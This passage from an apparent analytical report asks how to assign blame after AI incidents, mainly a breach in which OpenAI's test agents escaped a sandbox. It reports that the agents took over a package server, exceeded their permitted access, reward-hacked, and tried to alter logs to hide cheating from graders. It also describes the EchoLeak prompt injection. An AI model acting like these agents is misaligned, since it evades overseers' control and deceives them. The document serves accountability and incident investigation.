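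The best remedy for vague blame is to be precise about the failings. Instead of concluding that "the safety culture was weak", which spreads blame over everybody, an inquiry can conclude that "the head of infrastructure kept the shared login after two engineers had asked her to remove it". She can then answer that charge. Thompson recognises that this will not always account for the whole disaster. Even after investigators have identified every fault, the harm may be out of proportion to all of them combined.

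For the remainder he proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, the organisation gives particular people the job of looking for weaknesses in its structure and correcting them or recommending changes. If they neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure. These people need to be independent and also know the organisation well, which is hard to combine because inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with the people they oversee.

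OpenAI's promise to clarify who may pause a test and approve a restart could make responsibility clearer if the company names a post for each decision. Its promise to list the teams that must take part in a response could make it less clear, since each team can assume that another will stop the test.

### Reason's test for individual acts

Thompson's argument explains where to look for responsibility, but an investigator also needs a way to judge a particular act. Reason devised a series of questions for this purpose:

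1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs? If so, the blame is high, though lower for someone who was taking medicine for an illness.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may have been reckless. If they weren't, the fault lies more with the system.
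4. Would a comparable person have done the same? This is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, the error is probably blameless. A history of similar errors may be a reason for retraining, but it does not necessarily add to the blame.
5. If a comparable person would have acted differently, was there something wrong with the individual's training, selection or experience? If so, the error is still largely blameless. If not, it may have been negligent.

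For the substitution test, Reason suggests asking a "jury" of the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake. The jurors should imagine the events as they appeared at the time. An investigator should go through the questions separately for each unsafe act, because an accident usually involves several.

Without the question about training, the substitution test would lead to unfair blame for people who were poorly trained. Before the rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London, a technician wired a signal box incorrectly. He fails the substitution test because a properly trained technician would not have made this mistake. But he had largely taught himself, with little supervision, and the official inquiry found that he worked hard and wanted to do the job well. Reason blames those who had left him to pick up bad habits.

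James Reason thought that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts were blameless. He based this on experience and did not cite a count, so his estimate cannot replace examining the case at hand.

The substitution test has two weaknesses. The peers usually know the outcome, and it's hard to ignore a disaster when deciding whether one would have seen it coming. They may also share the bad habit. If every responder at a company dismisses network scans during hacking tests, the peers will clear the one who dismissed the wrong scan. That is fair to the responder, but it should make an investigator more interested in whoever let the habit develop. A guide from NHS Improvement, a body that supervised English hospitals, takes this approach, drawing on Reason's work. Even when a member of staff has been abusing drugs, it recommends a wider investigation into whether somebody could have recognised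 and dealt with the problem earlier.

### Marx on choices and outcomes

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, sorts conduct into three types by the kind of choice a person made. He described them in *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person has come to see as safe or justified. Recklessness is a choice to endanger others, like driving drunk. Marx would respond to error mainly by improving the system, add coaching for at-risk behaviour, and punish recklessness.

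Marx's categories have changed over the years. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) used four: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. *ISMP on Just Culture* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) lists five from his 2019 work. The boundaries are therefore a matter of judgement, and a company that adopts the scheme has to explain where it draws them.

Marx also insists that the outcome should not affect the judgement, and two of his examples from 2001 illustrate this. In one, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights, so the worker turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rules require labelling at the bedside. The worker then picks up somebody else's tube by mistake, and the patient has a fairly severe reaction to the wrong blood. In the other, a technologist forges a colleague's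 initials on a safety check because she doesn't want to speak to her supervisor. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed. Marx considers the technologist's conduct much worse because she knowingly bypassed a safeguard and lied about it, whereas the other worker did not realise that labelling the tubes elsewhere was a significant risk.

The worker with the tubes could be judged more harshly under Reason's test than under Marx's. She knowingly broke a rule, and if the rule was clear and workable, her act falls into Reason's category of possible recklessness. Marx would ask whether she recognised the danger. His question is better for deciding punishment, because people break minor rules all the time with good intentions. But people who avoid thinking about risk would benefit from it, so it needs Thompson's proviso that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

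### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist who wrote *Just Culture* (2007), objects that all such schemes depend on a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and that someone with power still has to draw it. Negligence is a judgment someone makes about an act, not a physical fact like a broken cable, and managers are usually in a better position to make that judgment about their staff than staff are to make it about managers.

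Marx concedes much of this, telling PSNet that the local culture ultimately decides what counts as reckless. When his firm surveyed hospital staff about people who had not washed their hands, their views of accountability differed radically depending on whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. Doctors tended to escape action when no harm had resulted. The nonprofit ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes organisations whose leaders can define all three categories correctly but whose personnel policies remain unjust.

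Defenders of just culture can reply that abolishing the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct would not remove managers' power to punish. Without a stated rule, managers can punish whomever they like, and employees cannot accuse them of breaking it. James Reason adds that a promise never to punish anyone would not be credible, since front-line workers generally know which colleagues are reckless and resent seeing them go unpunished. His jury of peers also takes some of the decision away from management.

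These are good reasons to keep a line, but they don't fully answer Dekker. A jury of engineers may protect an engineer from an unfair manager, but it won't help much if management sends only engineers before it. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reproduces a definition of just culture that covers "front-line operators and others". An AI developer that adopts such a rule should apply it to the people who approve tests as well as those who watch them, and nobody should rule on a case in which their own decisions are at issue.

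### Do non-punitive policies produce more reports?

The practical argument for just culture is that people will report mistakes if they don't expect to suffer for it. People repeat this claim more confidently than the usual evidence justifies.

Reason's strongest example is the reporting system NASA runs for American aviation. Pilots who report a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and averaged more than 2,500 a month in 1995. At British Airways, which promised that it would rarely discipline anyone over a reported incident, safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

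Each of these trends comes from a single scheme with no comparison group. Reason gives no figure for how many reports American pilots would have filed without the protection, and more flights would have produced more reports anyway. British Airways required its crews to report, so the increase may partly reflect better compliance. Both schemes combined protection from punishment with confidentiality, quick feedback and considerable effort to make reporting easy, and the figures cannot separate these effects. NASA's scheme also gives pilots who may face a penalty a positive reason to report, a stronger incentive than a general promise not to punish.

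Marx cites testimony from Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor, that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Leape blamed a punitive environment. But busy staff who expected nothing to come of a report might also have kept quiet, and the percentage doesn't show how many people stayed silent out of fear.

More reporting does not necessarily reduce accidents either. In a Swedish study that Reason describes, workers suggested more improvements under a new incident-reporting scheme, but accidents did not fall significantly. After the participants were trained to recognise critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56 per cent, but their frequency stayed the same. The study did not test the effect of punishment.

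These figures show that a scheme with strong protections can attract a large and lasting flow of reports, but not how much of that flow is due to the protections. For better evidence, an AI developer could introduce protections in some teams before others and compare how many near misses each team reports. It could also check the results against its logs, much as British Airways scanned flight recorders for unsafe events without identifying the crew to management.

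### Judging the advice of 27 June

Nothing suggests that the on-call staff who advised against stopping the June test intended harm or were unfit for work, so the first question is whether they broke a procedure. By August OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and said it was adding a misaligned-behaviour protocol to it. The company has not disclosed whether the plan covered the alarm in June, or what instructions it contained for on-call staff.

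If no procedure applied, the substitution test comes next. To run it properly, an investigator could give several experienced responders the same alert, logs and instructions, without telling them what happened in July, and ask what they would advise. Some would probably have let the agents' test continue, as the on-call staff did, while others might have stopped it once they saw what the agents were doing on the package server. If the on-call staff had been trained to deal with human intruders but not groups of AI agents, Reason would put most of the fault on the company even if the staff failed the substitution test.

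On the published facts, the advice looks like an honest misjudgement under poor instructions. Several missing facts could change that.

| Missing fact | What would strengthen the case against the responders | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A clear rule told them to escalate, and they knew it | No rule covered agents that communicated or moved through the network |
| Authority | They could stop the test themselves | Only the research team could stop it |
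| Earlier sightings | Somebody had told them about the internet access in May | They thought this was the first such event |
| Content of the advice | They left out the message board | They described it fully, and the recipient chose to continue |
| Workload | They had time to investigate and did not use it | They were handling many alarms at once |
| Usual practice | Colleagues normally stopped tests in such cases | Managers had criticised people for stopping tests |

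The advice is also less closely connected to the breach than it appears from the sequence of events. In July the agents got out through a different flaw in the package server, so stopping the June test would not in itself have closed that route. Stopping it might have led the responders to discover the agents' administrator access, and perhaps to a longer pause. The responders are therefore more directly connected with the extra week of access than with the Hugging Face breach. The quality of their advice would have been the same if the agents had never reached Hugging Face, so on Marx's principle the responders should be judged the same way in either case.

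### Judging the person who approves a restart

The same questions apply to whoever approved the restart on 7 July, assuming this was a senior person. Again there is no sign of malice, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had a procedure for approving restarts. If the approver was responsible for writing one, its absence excuses them much less than it would excuse a responder.

The approver's best defence is that staff had repaired the server, because a person who orders repairs is not obviously disregarding a risk. OpenAI also did not yet know about the flaw that agents used next.

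But the approver did not need to foresee that particular flaw. On 6 July, the day before the restart, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw that agents had used to take control of the server. Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew by then that the server had contained a serious and previously unknown weakness. If that person also knew that agents in a hacking test had found it, the natural conclusion was that such agents might find another. The approver should have asked what would stop the agents from getting out again, and a fix for the first flaw was not a full answer.

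The substitution test must compare the approver with peers who have the same authority. A competent executive could have restarted only the tests that did not need the package server, required someone to try to break the repairs, or waited until monitoring was in place. The approver also had more time than an on-call responder, because the decision to resume the tests could have waited.

The jury should include people who run dangerous tests in other fields, not just executives at rival developers. Those executives face similar pressure to move quickly and might all say that they would have restarted, which would excuse the whole industry for a shared bad habit. Executives also help to set the standards that a responder has to work within. The jury should therefore ask what a careful person with the approver's powers would have done.

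An approver might also claim to have been pressured by superiors. Thompson compares this to the sea captain in Aristotle who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and people should judge it against the options he had. If the chief executive had ordered the tests to resume that day, the approver could perhaps have insisted on smaller ones, but most of the blame would pass to the chief executive.

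In Marx's terms, an approver who sincerely thought the repairs were sufficient was at worst taking an at-risk shortcut. An approver who knew that agents had taken control of the server, doubted the repairs and approved the restart anyway was reckless. If no senior person approved the restart because engineers could resume tests whenever the server was working, whoever was responsible for the restart process is at fault for allowing this.

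### Blaming an employee, a contractor or the model

Companies have used all three explanations for failures involving AI. Each can be true and still leave out the people who made the failure likely.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review process, and promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review.

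If Babuschkin's account is true, the February change was a well-meant mistake by someone who could alter a public product alone. Whoever let the company work that way deserves at least as much attention as the employee. The individual may have been more at fault for the May change, because getting round a review is normally deliberate. But by then xAI's leaders had known for three months that one person could make such a change. Thompson's argument about design is most persuasive here, because people with the authority to correct a weakness had already seen it cause trouble. Blaming the employee's former workplace did not explain why the weakness was still there.

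In 2026 Meta attributed a breach during a test to its contractor Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. A specialist contractor is not necessarily a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure it had little power to prevent. If Irregular designed the test environment, connected it to the network and watched the alarms, it may have had more control than anyone at Meta and could deserve most of the blame. But the developer still chooses the contractor, decides which model to hand over and can demand proof that the environment is sealed. To divide the blame fairly, an investigator would want the contract and the messages about how to set up the test. If Meta's staff had approved a faulty configuration or refused to pay for a safer one, they would share responsibility for the contractor's error.

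Describing OpenAI's models as "rogue" puts the blame on the models and makes their operators seem like bystanders. In Elish's examples, by contrast, people blame the operator and the machine keeps its reputation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press in an article carried by WTOP that this framing deflects some of the criticism from the company. He pointed out that people had decided to switch off safeguards. Other experts in the article thought it was a sign of danger that the models had caused trouble so cleverly without human direction.

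Both points are right. Cools overstates the case when he says that the system "followed specific instructions", because there is no evidence that anyone instructed it to attack Hugging Face. The absence of such an instruction clears OpenAI's staff of intending the attack, which separates them from people who use AI to commit a crime, but it does not rule out negligence.

"Rogue" also suggests that the behaviour came from nowhere, which OpenAI's own findings contradict. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. On 8 May, two months before the breach, an agent that couldn't complete a spreadsheet task offline tried to break through the package server to reach the internet.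 Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that agents were probing their surroundings and communicating increasingly often during training, and that this "was not that hidden".

He was writing with hindsight, and a pattern that looks plain in a published timeline may have been hard to find among millions of logged actions. Whether people at OpenAI should have seen it depends on who was responsible for looking, and whether they had the tools and time to do so. Calling the model rogue doesn't answer either question. OpenAI's own word, "misaligned", describes more exactly how the agents behaved, but neither word identifies who trained them or who let the tests go on.

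## How do investigators trace a failure from the front line to senior decisions?

To find out who let the tests go on, investigators have to start with an alarm, a log file or a damaged system and work upwards. They usually save the records first, then build a timeline, interview the people in it, and pick out the decisions that mattered. This order helps because records disappear quickly, and an investigator who settles on a culprit early tends to collect evidence only about that person.

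### From the records to the decisions

Saving the records often conflicts with stopping the damage. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. They had good reason to hurry, but every deletion changes the evidence, so responders should copy a system before they clean it. OpenAI did keep the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July. Records of what people did are easier to lose. Chat systems may delete messages after a set period, and few people think to copy the on-call rota. An investigator should ask for both on the first day, along with emails, meeting notes and requests for staff or money.

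A useful timeline records when each event happened, who learned of it, and when. For example, agents took control of the package server on 26 June, but responders apparently found out only in July. Someone who confused the two dates would blame the responders for ignoring a takeover they did not know about.

The timeline also has to include people's decisions. OpenAI's table of key technical events starts on 20 April 2026, when an agent first wrote a file to the server, and gives many of the agents' actions to the minute. But OpenAI left out the sighting by its staff in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, although all three appear elsewhere in the report. Those omissions are defensible in a technical table, but an investigator who relied on it would be able to identify very few people to interview.

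Interviews work best soon after the event, with one person at a time. The interviewer asks a responder to go through the shift in order, shows her only what was on her screen at each point, and asks what she expected to happen next. This kind of reconstruction is central to Sidney Dekker's handbook on investigating human error, *The Field Guide* (2017). The interviewer then asks her manager what he heard from her. If she remembers sending a warning and he doesn't remember receiving one, the message logs can often show whether she sent it.

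By then the file may contain hundreds of decisions. A decision deserves close study if a different choice would probably have prevented or limited the harm, and if the person had a real alternative. For each of these, the investigator asks what the person knew, what they wanted, and what they were able to do. Meeting records and the messages the person opened help show what they knew. Targets, deadlines, and what people at the company get praised or criticised for help show what they wanted. What they were able to do depends on their authority, time, staff and money.

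Asking what people were able to do usually leads investigators to more senior staff. If a responder could not stop a test, someone either decided not to give responders that power or never thought about it, and the investigator can ask the same questions about that person. The investigator continues until they reach people who could have changed the conditions and had no good reason not to.

### Knowing how the story ended

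Investigators know an outcome that the people they are judging did not, and this knowledge makes events look more predictable than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, known as hindsight bias, in three experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on a real but obscure event, such as Britain's war against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, with a list of four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told how the event ended. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

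Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. False reports had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among those who had not been told the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reports of unlikely outcomes had the greatest effect, which is a concern for anyone investigating a new kind of AI failure.

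The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, after a breach, one log entry among thousands can look like an obvious warning.

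Trying to ignore the outcome made little difference. In the second experiment, 80 students knew the reported outcome but had to answer as if they did not, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Investigators face a similar task when they judge what somebody else could have foreseen.

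The evidence has become less secure since 1975. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat the work, lists two failures and one success. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. After one of the failures, in 2025, Seda and colleagues suggested that the original experiment does not replicate well. The students in the original work were also judging distant wars and psychiatric patients, and an engineer reading logs may do better or worse. The size of the effect in a real inquiry is therefore unknown, but the precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking anyway.

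Since telling people to forget the outcome does little, precautions against hindsight have to be part of the procedure. Investigators can give whoever judges a decision only the records that existed at the time. They can also count the similar alarms that turned out to be harmless. If responders had investigated 50 network scans during hacking tests and found them all harmless, treating another as harmless would look much more reasonable. Fischhoff's *Judgment and Decision Making* gives an example of what happens without this count. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, people blamed the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried among many others.

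Some investigators also choose their words to avoid hindsight bias. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, which summarises a handbook by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of it. Avoiding these phrases is useful in a first draft, but an inquiry into responsibility eventually has to conclude that somebody should have acted differently, and banning the words would mostly protect people who deserve criticism. The investigator should reach that conclusion only after working out how things looked at the time.

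### How far up each method goes

Even an investigator who avoids hindsight may stop too early. The common methods differ mainly in how far up they go.

In the "five whys" method, which Toyota made famous, the investigator asks why something happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. Suppose again that an engineer opens a network port and a model wipes a dental clinic's records. The model got out because the port was open, and the port was open because the engineer's instructions told her to open it. The instructions were wrong because nobody had updated them. Nobody had updated them because the security team was too small, and the team was too small because the company had not hired more people. The chain ends there without reaching the research director, who had ordered the security lead to skip his check. An investigator who had asked why nobody checked the port would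 have reached the director almost at once. The method is quick and good enough for a minor fault, but it follows only one line of causes, so its findings depend heavily on which line the investigator chooses.

James Reason's Swiss cheese model accounts for accidents with several causes. It represents a company's defences as slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes on the front line, and others are weaknesses that designers and managers may have left years earlier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a related checklist that aviation investigators use, which has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. The checklist covers the top of the company but leaves out regulators. Listing weaknesses also does not explain how a decision at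 one level created a weakness at another.

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen designed the AcciMap to show those connections. It is a diagram with government at the top, followed by regulators, company management, technical managers and staff, and the equipment at the bottom. Arrows link each decision to its effects. For the clinic, arrows would lead from the launch date to the research director's order, then to the skipped check, and then to the open port. A regulator that had never required such checks could also appear. The diagram shows who influenced whom, but the investigator still has to work out what each of them should have done.

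Leveson's investigation method, CAST, is based on the idea that safety is a matter of control. Each level of the hierarchy controls the one below through orders, rules and money, and needs reports from that level to do so properly. For each level, the investigator records its responsibilities, its unsafe actions and omissions, the circumstances at the time, and what the people there wrongly believed.

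One of Leveson's slides shows why she was dissatisfied with simple causal chains. In it, a ferry capsizes because somebody overslept, a deckhand did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and the captain was in a hurry to leave. All of these people were crew, and an investigator who stopped with them would not have asked who set the timetable or whether the captain had any way to see that the doors were open.

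### The steps of CAST

Ecosyste.ms gives five steps:

1. Assemble the basic facts. The investigator defines the system, the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the limits that should have prevented the hazard. The events go down without conclusions or blame, together with the questions they raise.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent this hazard.
3. Examine each part of the structure. The aim is to explain why it did not prevent the loss, and why people thought they were doing the right thing.
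4. Look for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, money problems, the culture, or changes over time.
5. Recommend improvements, make somebody responsible for each, and check later whether they worked.

CAST takes time and skill to use. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, found that lack of time and knowledge limited its use in healthcare. *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021) describes a trial with staff of the US nuclear regulator, who learned the method without much trouble but needed practice on a larger, more realistic case. An AI developer could reasonably use five whys for a crashed server and keep CAST for something like the Hugging Face breach.

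### Who controlled the restart of 7 July?

The restart of the hacking tests is a good example because OpenAI has published who holds several of the relevant duties but not who approved the restart. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare advise students to define the hazard as a state of the whole system. Here, the hazard could be that agents capable of breaking into computers were running in a sandbox they could escape. To prevent this, nobody should have restarted the tests until somebody had shown that the agents could not get out.

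The table shows the control structure from the bottom up. Its contents come from OpenAI's published documents, except for California's reporting law and the entries marked as inferences.

| Level | Duty | Information before the restart | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responders | Investigate alarms and advise on whether to stop a test | The message board, from 27 June; signs of a takeover of the server, from 5 July | Whether the responders in July had read what their colleagues found in June |
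| Researchers running the tests | Set up and start the tests (inference) | The server's failure and repair (inference) | Who started the tests, and who told them they could |
| Leaders in charge of detection and response | Direct the response and approve the repairs (inference) | The takeover (inference), but not the message board, by OpenAI's account | Whether they approved the restart or knew about it |
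| Safety Advisory Group | Assess models and safeguards, and advise the company's leadership | Nothing published | Whether it reviewed tests of research prototypes |
| Chief executive | Accept the remaining risk when a model is deployed, and provide staff and money | Nothing published | Whether he knew of the takeover, and whether he had set a deadline |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee safety and security, and demand reports if it wants them | Nothing published | Whether it had ever asked about internal tests |
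| Public authorities | Enforce the law; California also requires reports of some serious incidents | Nothing published | Whether OpenAI told any authority about the takeover |

In a CAST diagram, downward arrows represent orders, rules and money, and upward arrows represent alarms and reports. Before the restart, alarms reached the responders, but by OpenAI's account news of the message board did not reach their leaders. There is no public evidence that any report went above those leaders. OpenAI mentions regular updates to its executives only after it had identified the scope of the agents' activity later in July.

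One possible inference from these facts is that OpenAI treated the takeover as a server problem that was solved once the server was safe to use. The repairs it described all limited what agents could do with the server. It did not describe anyone asking, before the restart, why agents had attacked the server or whether they would do it again. If nobody had the job of asking, each person could have done their own job well and the tests would still have restarted too soon. The fault would then lie mainly with whoever should have assigned that job.

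A manager may instead have asked, understood the danger and accepted it, which would put far more blame on one person. Investigators could use the records to tell which happened. The test-scheduling software should show which account started the first test on 7 July. The account's user can explain who gave permission, and the notes from the 5 July incident should show what that person had read.

### How the Columbia inquiry reached budgets, deadlines and culture

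The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) is a good example of an inquiry that traced a failure up to senior leaders. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. In a test for the Board, a piece of foam fired at a wing panel made a hole about 40 centimetres across. After establishing the physical cause, the Board devoted much of its report to why NASA had kept flying shuttles that shed foam. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

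The Board used budget figures to show the financial pressure on NASA, which had lost about 13 per cent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002. It also found schedule pressure from a deadline of 19 February 2004 for completing a main stage of the International Space Station. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

The Board then connected the deadline to managers' decisions about an earlier foam strike. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster. Managers ordered a study, but they did not classify the event as a serious anomaly, and they let the study's due date slip until after Columbia's launch. Stopping to fix the foam would have threatened the deadline. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team wrote in an email that the reasoning for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is".

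The Board based its description of the culture on what people had done. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers did not obtain them. The engineers ended up having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

Some of these findings are stronger than others. The email and the moved date show what particular managers knew and did under pressure. The budget finding is weaker, because the cuts affected everything at NASA and nobody can show that more money would have been spent on fixing the foam. The Board's view that culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam is a judgement, since culture's contribution can't be measured. An inquiry into OpenAI's restart would need evidence as specific as the moved date.

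### Do systemic findings let individuals escape?

Some people will object that attributing a disaster to budgets, deadlines and culture lets executives avoid responsibility, because it implies that no particular person caused it. The summary of CAST advises investigators to "ask why and how, not who". A chief executive choosing a method for an inquiry into his own company might prefer CAST for that reason.

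Inquiries that stop at the front line shield executives more than systemic inquiries do, because they never examine executives' decisions. An investigator using CAST must write about every level, including the chief executive's. Systemic findings can also name people. The Columbia Board named managers and printed their emails, but refused to explain the accident by their mistakes alone. It also held that leaders create an organisation's culture and are responsible for changing it.

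This answers the objection only if the report records the decision, the post of the person who made it, and what that person knew. If a duty had not been assigned to anyone, as may have been the case for the restart, the report should identify the post that had the power to assign it. A board or a court can then use these facts to apply the tests for blame separately.

### What records do AI agents leave?

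An AI agent often leaves a written record of its reasoning as well as its actions, which machines don't provide in plane or factory accidents. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. "Cognitive" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person.

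Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, documentation of each version, and details of the agents' tools so that investigators can identify the causes of a failure. If the failure happened during testing, investigators also need the test settings and alarm records. All of these can lead investigators to the people involved.

| Record | What it can show about the agent | Where it leads among people |
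|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including prompts and written reasoning | What the agent saw, planned and did | Who wrote its instructions, and whether anybody read the transcript at the time |
| Model version and change log | Which training or update may have changed its behaviour | Who approved that version for testing |
| Tool logs | What the agent could reach, and how it got access | Who gave it access |
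| Evaluation settings | Which safeguards were off, and how long the agent could work | Who accepted the extra risk |
| Alarm records | When its behaviour triggered an alert | Who received the alert, and what they did |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025, shows how little an outsider can learn without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's private data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first explanation would suggest teaching the model to distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's, and the second, training it to refuse malicious ones.

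Investigators need to know which model was involved in each event, because similar behaviour can have different causes. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server after finding material for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in its storage. These agents ran on a different unreleased model from the one behind the Hugging Face breach. An investigator who assumed that one model had done everything might blame only that model's training and never ask why the material was still there.

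Investigators should check transcripts against other evidence, because an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not detect cheating, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Still, agents controlled the package server for more than a week, so investigators should trust logs stored elsewhere more than the server's own.

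Developers also have to keep records long enough for investigators to use them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept what users typed and what its models replied for 30 days, or up to two years when it detected a policy violation. That rule covered customer data, and developers may keep records of internal tests for longer. But OpenAI connected its agents to the breach 91 days after an agent first wrote a file to the server, and a 30-day limit would have erased the early evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer for riskier uses, even before anyone reports a problem. They also want developers to preserve the AI system's exact version and settings so investigators can re-run the event. OpenAI moved copies of the research model into restricted storage after the breach, which should make this possible.

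*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. Mylius, whose work it mentions, used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports, and METR used AI to help read the logs of the July breach. These tools make large files manageable but are limited to what the files contain. Ezell and colleagues' categories also stop at developers' choices about design and training, without covering the managers behind them. A developer could make those managers much easier to trace by recording, with every change to a test's settings, who approved it and what risk they thought they were accepting.

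## What evidence shows that senior leaders knew, or should have known?

An executive who could have stopped a dangerous test may say afterwards that nobody told him about the danger. This is sometimes true, but finding out may have been part of his job. Investigators therefore have to ask both what he knew and what he should have known, and they need different evidence to answer each question.

### Degrees of involvement

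Leaders can be involved in a failure in several ways, from ordering the dangerous act to never setting up a way for warnings to reach them. The examples in this table are invented and concern a hacking test like OpenAI's.

| Degree | Example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The chief executive tells researchers to switch off monitoring so that the test finishes by Friday | The instruction, or matching accounts from people who heard it |
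| Approving | A research director signs a request to run the test without monitoring | The signature, and the papers she had when she signed |
| Knowing and not stopping | A head of security reads that agents have got online and lets the test run | Proof that he read the message in time, and that he had the authority to stop the test |
| Wilful blindness | An executive suspects an escape and asks a colleague not to send him the report | Signs of the suspicion, and a step he took to avoid confirming it |
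| Recklessness | A director knows that agents escaped last week, doubts the repair, and restarts the test anyway | Proof that she saw the risk, and that she had no good reason to take it |
| Constructive knowledge | A head of security misses an escape described in weekly reports that he is supposed to read | His duties, the reports he received, and what competent people in his post would have noticed |
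| Failing to build a channel | On-call staff have no way to reach anyone who can stop a test at the weekend | The on-call instructions, earlier warnings that went nowhere, and proof that fixing this was the leader's job |

The degrees run roughly from most to least direct involvement, but more direct involvement does not always mean more blame. A chief executive who approves a test after a careful briefing may have done nothing wrong, while one who ignores requests for an emergency contact for years may deserve severe criticism, even if he never heard about the test that went wrong.

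Wilful blindness and constructive knowledge both involve a leader who lacks the information, but a wilfully blind leader suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, whereas a leader with constructive knowledge may suspect nothing. An executive who tells staff to bring him solutions instead of problems discourages bad news, but he is wilfully blind only if he also suspects something in particular.

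A leader accused of missing a problem he should have known about often answers that the reports never reached him. This is a good defence if someone else decided which reports he received, but if he decided, it is evidence that he failed to set up a way for them to reach him.

Earlier accidents can be strong evidence that a leader should have known. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the oil company BP and the rig owner Transocean had each had important safety failures. An article from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that those failures would have led their boards and chief executives to rethink safety. Similarly, if an AI developer's leaders have read about one escape, they can hardly claim that they could not have imagined a second.

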